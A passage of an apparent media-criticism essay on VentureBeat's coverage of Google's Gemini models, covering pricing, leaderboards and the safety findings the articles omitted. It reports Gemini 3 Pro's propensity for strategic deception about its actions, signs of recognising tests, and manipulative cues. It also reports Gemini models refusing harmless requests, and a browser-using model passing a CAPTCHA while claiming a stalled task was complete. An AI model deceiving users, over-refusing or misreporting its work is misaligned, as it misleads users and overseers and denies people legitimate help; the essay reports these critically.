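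The sum of input and output prices is a crude measure, since few customers buy equal amounts of each. If a company feeds in a 100,000-token contract and gets a 5,000-token summary, Gemini 3 Pro costs 26 cents (20 for input and 6 for output) and GPT-5.1 costs 17.5 cents. Gemini is therefore 49% more expensive for this customer, compared with 24% based on the table's totals. The real difference also depends on how many tokens each model uses to reach an answer, which isn't included in price lists.

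The choice of rivals also helps make Google look cheap. The only Anthropic model included is Claude Opus 4.1, at $90, but VentureBeat's own coding article in May had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 and $15, or $18 in total.

Franzen attributed Google's position to its infrastructure and reach as well as its model quality. Google makes its own AI chips, owns its data centers, and put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the day the model launched. The company reported more than 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than 2 billion for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. The AI Overviews figure is weaker evidence of demand for Gemini, because people see those summaries whether or not they wanted an AI model. Still, leaderboards don't measure these advantages, and Google could keep them even as its ranking rose and fell.

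Google's rank in web development soon fell. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) for December 16, four weeks after the launch, ranked an Anthropic model first with 1518 points and Google's best entry fourth with 1481. The margins of error meant that Google's entry could have been anywhere from second to fifth. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, most recently with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it released to the public on November 10, 2026.

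## Google's own statements on safety and refusals

Franzen had two outside rankings to compare with Google's claims about Gemini 3's abilities, but only Google's account of its safety. The safety section of his VentureBeat article is two sentences long. In the first, Google calls Gemini 3 its most secure model yet, citing less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), stronger resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads) and better protection against misuse. The second names two outside groups that worked with Google, Apollo and Vaultis, and mentions tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. An earlier summary of Google's press call contains much of the same information.

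Neither passage includes any safety test results. Google published many results that month in two documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is an eight-page summary. The 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, covers only severe risks.

### How the framework works

Google built the framework around "critical capability levels." A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google also sets a lower alert threshold for each level, to identify models that could reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model crosses this threshold, Google's experts examine whether it has reached the critical level too.

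Google DeepMind dates the first version of the framework to May 17, 2024, and the third to September 22, 2025. The third version, which it applied to Gemini 3 Pro, covers four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; and harmful manipulation of people. Google also runs exploratory tests for misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

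Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level. Franzen left out both this conclusion, which was the main reassurance, and the warnings.

### What the Gemini 3 article left out

The warning most relevant to VentureBeat's readers was about deception. Outside testers put Gemini 3 Pro in situations where it could gain an advantage by misleading people, for instance about the actions it had taken, and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances." Google DeepMind's experts accepted that this could in rare cases affect users when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself. They thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was bad at hiding its actions and at working out its own situation. It passed one of four tests of stealth and three of 11 tests of situational awareness.

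Franzen presented agents as central to the release. He described Gemini Agent, which goes through a user's inbox and drafts replies, and mentioned that it asks for approval before sensitive actions. But approval protects users less if the agent might mislead them about what it has already done. Someone who read both Franzen's and Google's accounts could not tell who had found the deception, because Franzen named outside testers without giving their findings and Google did not say whose findings it was reporting.

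In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older test set, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. This put it above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the first to reach. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, and Google judged it below the critical level.

Google counted 11 challenges as solved, each of which required only one success in 75 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would solve such a challenge about 98% of the time. Google also gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search, and more steps than the older models, and it warned that the scores were not strictly comparable.

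In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it wasn't told to persuade. A separate study with 610 people found no significant difference in how well the two models changed minds, though both did better than flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro also showed signs of recognizing that it was in an artificial environment. In one training run, its written reasoning included the line "My trust in reality is fading." Google looked for cases where the model had underperformed on purpose and found none. Still, if a model can recognize a test, its good behavior during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

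The article doesn't mention refusals, although they were half of the problem in 2024. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists a +3.7% change in "unjustified refusals" from Gemini 2.5 Pro and labels it "non-egregious." This probably means that Gemini 3 Pro refused harmless requests slightly more often than its predecessor, because Google used that label for losses, and the equivalent figure in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* is −10.4%, without the label. However, Google's description of the test could suggest that a higher score is better. Google wrote that it had kept such refusals low, but outsiders cannot check this because it published only the change and not the refusal rate.

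Readers can't check the article's two most specific safety claims, on sycophancy and prompt injection, against Google's two documents. Neither document has a score for sycophancy. For prompt injection, Google listed defenses, such as classifiers that look for hidden instructions, but didn't report how often they work. A reader's comment at the newsletter thezvi offers some outside support on sycophancy. It cites SpiralBench, a benchmark on which Gemini 3 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but got a middling result overall. On the "most secure" claim, Google reported fewer successful jailbreaks than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still listed jailbreaks among the model's main risks and called them an open research problem.

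### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

VentureBeat covered an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, in August 2025. Google sold access to this slower model, meant for hard problems, through a $249.99-a-month subscription. The archived article has no byline, so it is not evidence of how Franzen covers safety.

VentureBeat usefully warned customers that the public model was weaker than the version that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, had announced on X that the gold-medal model was now available, then added a "quick correction" that this was a faster variation (both statements reproduced in Willison, 2025). The gold-medal model had earned 35 of 42 points, or 83%, while the public version scored 60.7%, enough for a bronze. VentureBeat blurred the distinction near the end of its article by telling companies they could now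 use "a Math Olympiad medal-winning model."

The article also correctly reported that Deep Think refused harmless prompts more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It added that Google was actively investigating this, which seems to come from a misreading of Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). Google mentioned the refusals in that piece, then wrote in a new paragraph that it was "taking a deeper look at risks that come with increased complexity," referring to the severe risks that the framework covers. Tom's Guide's *Google's new Deep Think feature is here* discussed the two subjects separately.

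Google's post referred readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for details. In the card, the company concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it had not yet determined whether the model had reached the critical level. The company relied partly on 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, who judged that the model gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages of an attack. Other tests showed that the model did not consistently help with every important stage. Google released the model with additional safeguards, including filters, monitoring and the power to disable accounts.

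VentureBeat mentioned none of this. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* did, but imprecisely. It reported that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, when Google had concluded that it did. It also described the threshold as meaning that the model could significantly help people with few resources develop such weapons, which is close to Google's definition of the critical level. Google had not yet determined whether the model had reached that level. In the Gemini 3 report in November, Google DeepMind concluded after further analysis that Deep Think had not.

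According to the same report, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold in this area. Google had changed the test in the meantime, so this result does not show that the newer model was less capable. The old test was whether a model could significantly help a poorly resourced person with certain scientific work, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. The new test is whether the model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, which Google considers closer to real-world risk. Google revised the framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, describes a new set of "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment before a model becomes critical. Readers therefore can't learn much about how strict the test was from a mention of the framework by name, like the one in Franzen's article.

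Under one of Deep Think's safeguards, Google's software flags suspicious conversations, and people then review the flagged prompts and answers. This would have interested VentureBeat's readers even if they had no concern about weapons, because a company whose chemists want to discuss unpublished research with Deep Think would need to know that people might read those conversations.

### Computer Use and the CAPTCHA

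In October 2025, VentureBeat covered Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that operates a web browser. This article has no confirmed byline either, but its writer tried the product. The model receives the user's task, a screenshot and a history of its past actions, then proposes the next click or keystroke. After the software carries out the action, the model gets a new screenshot and continues.

VentureBeat listed three safeguards. A separate safety service inspects each action before it happens. Developers can block certain actions or require the user to confirm them. The model also has built-in protections against actions that could compromise security or break Google's rules. In the article's example, the model encounters a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model would propose clicking the checkbox but flag the action for confirmation, "ensuring the system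 does not proceed without human oversight."

Earlier in the same article, the author asked the model to find solar lights on Amazon. When a CAPTCHA appeared, the author was "delighted to watch" as the model picked out the squares containing a motorcycle and passed within seconds. The author did not mention any request for confirmation. The model may have made one, or Browserbase, which hosted the demonstration, may have approved such steps automatically. The article does not connect the test with the safeguard, although the test was direct evidence on whether the safeguard worked as Google described.

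The model then stalled before finishing the shopping task, but still displayed a message saying it was complete. This is a serious problem for a business that plans to leave such a tool unattended, and Google's statements in the article gave no indication of it.

### The later image tools

In March 2025, Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the ability to generate images itself, whereas the 2024 chatbot had relied on a separate image model. Asking for a picture of the Founding Fathers would have been a simple way to test whether the new design had the same fault.

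Fast Feed's *Google's native multimodal AI image generation in Gemini 2.0 Flash impresses*, a five-sentence summary of VentureBeat's story, covers creating and editing pictures through conversation. It doesn't mention the 2024 pause or pictures of people, though the full story may. In November 2025, Google released Nano Banana Pro, formally named Gemini 3 Pro Image. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, people rated several aspects of image quality. High ratings would not show that Google had fixed the 2024 problem, since a well-drawn picture of the Founding Fathers can still be historically inaccurate. It is unconfirmed whether Franzen tested either tool on pictures of people or revisited the 2024 failure when they came out.

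### The launch-day defense

Franzen's Gemini 3 article appeared on launch day, for readers who buy and deploy software. It covered at length what they needed to know about the model's price, availability and capabilities. Reporters had not always had safety documents to consult. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the company still had not published a model card for it. For Gemini 3, according to the comment at thezvi, Google published the card and safety results along with the model.

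A deadline is a reasonable excuse for missing the deception finding on page 17 of the longer report, but a weaker one for ignoring the model card, which lists the critical levels and the cybersecurity alert on a single page. Franzen knew about the card, since he wrote about a leaked table of benchmark scores from it.

Franzen's omissions were relevant to his business readers. A customer-service chatbot that refuses harmless questions costs a business money. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email would find the deception finding more useful than Google's general assurance about sycophancy. Franzen could have reported that finding, along with Google's view that severe harm was very unlikely, in one sentence.

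Franzen gave safety more prominence a year later, when it determined who could use a model. In *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (October 28, 2026), he reported that Google was limiting the new model to selected cybersecurity defenders while it worked on guardrails, and his headline mentioned the restriction. The article's summary also warned that Carbon hallucinated, or made things up, more often than Google's previous flagship on a test of factual knowledge. Thirteen days later, in *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026), he reported the general release and noted that a cybersecurity version with fewer guardrails was still available only through the restricted program.
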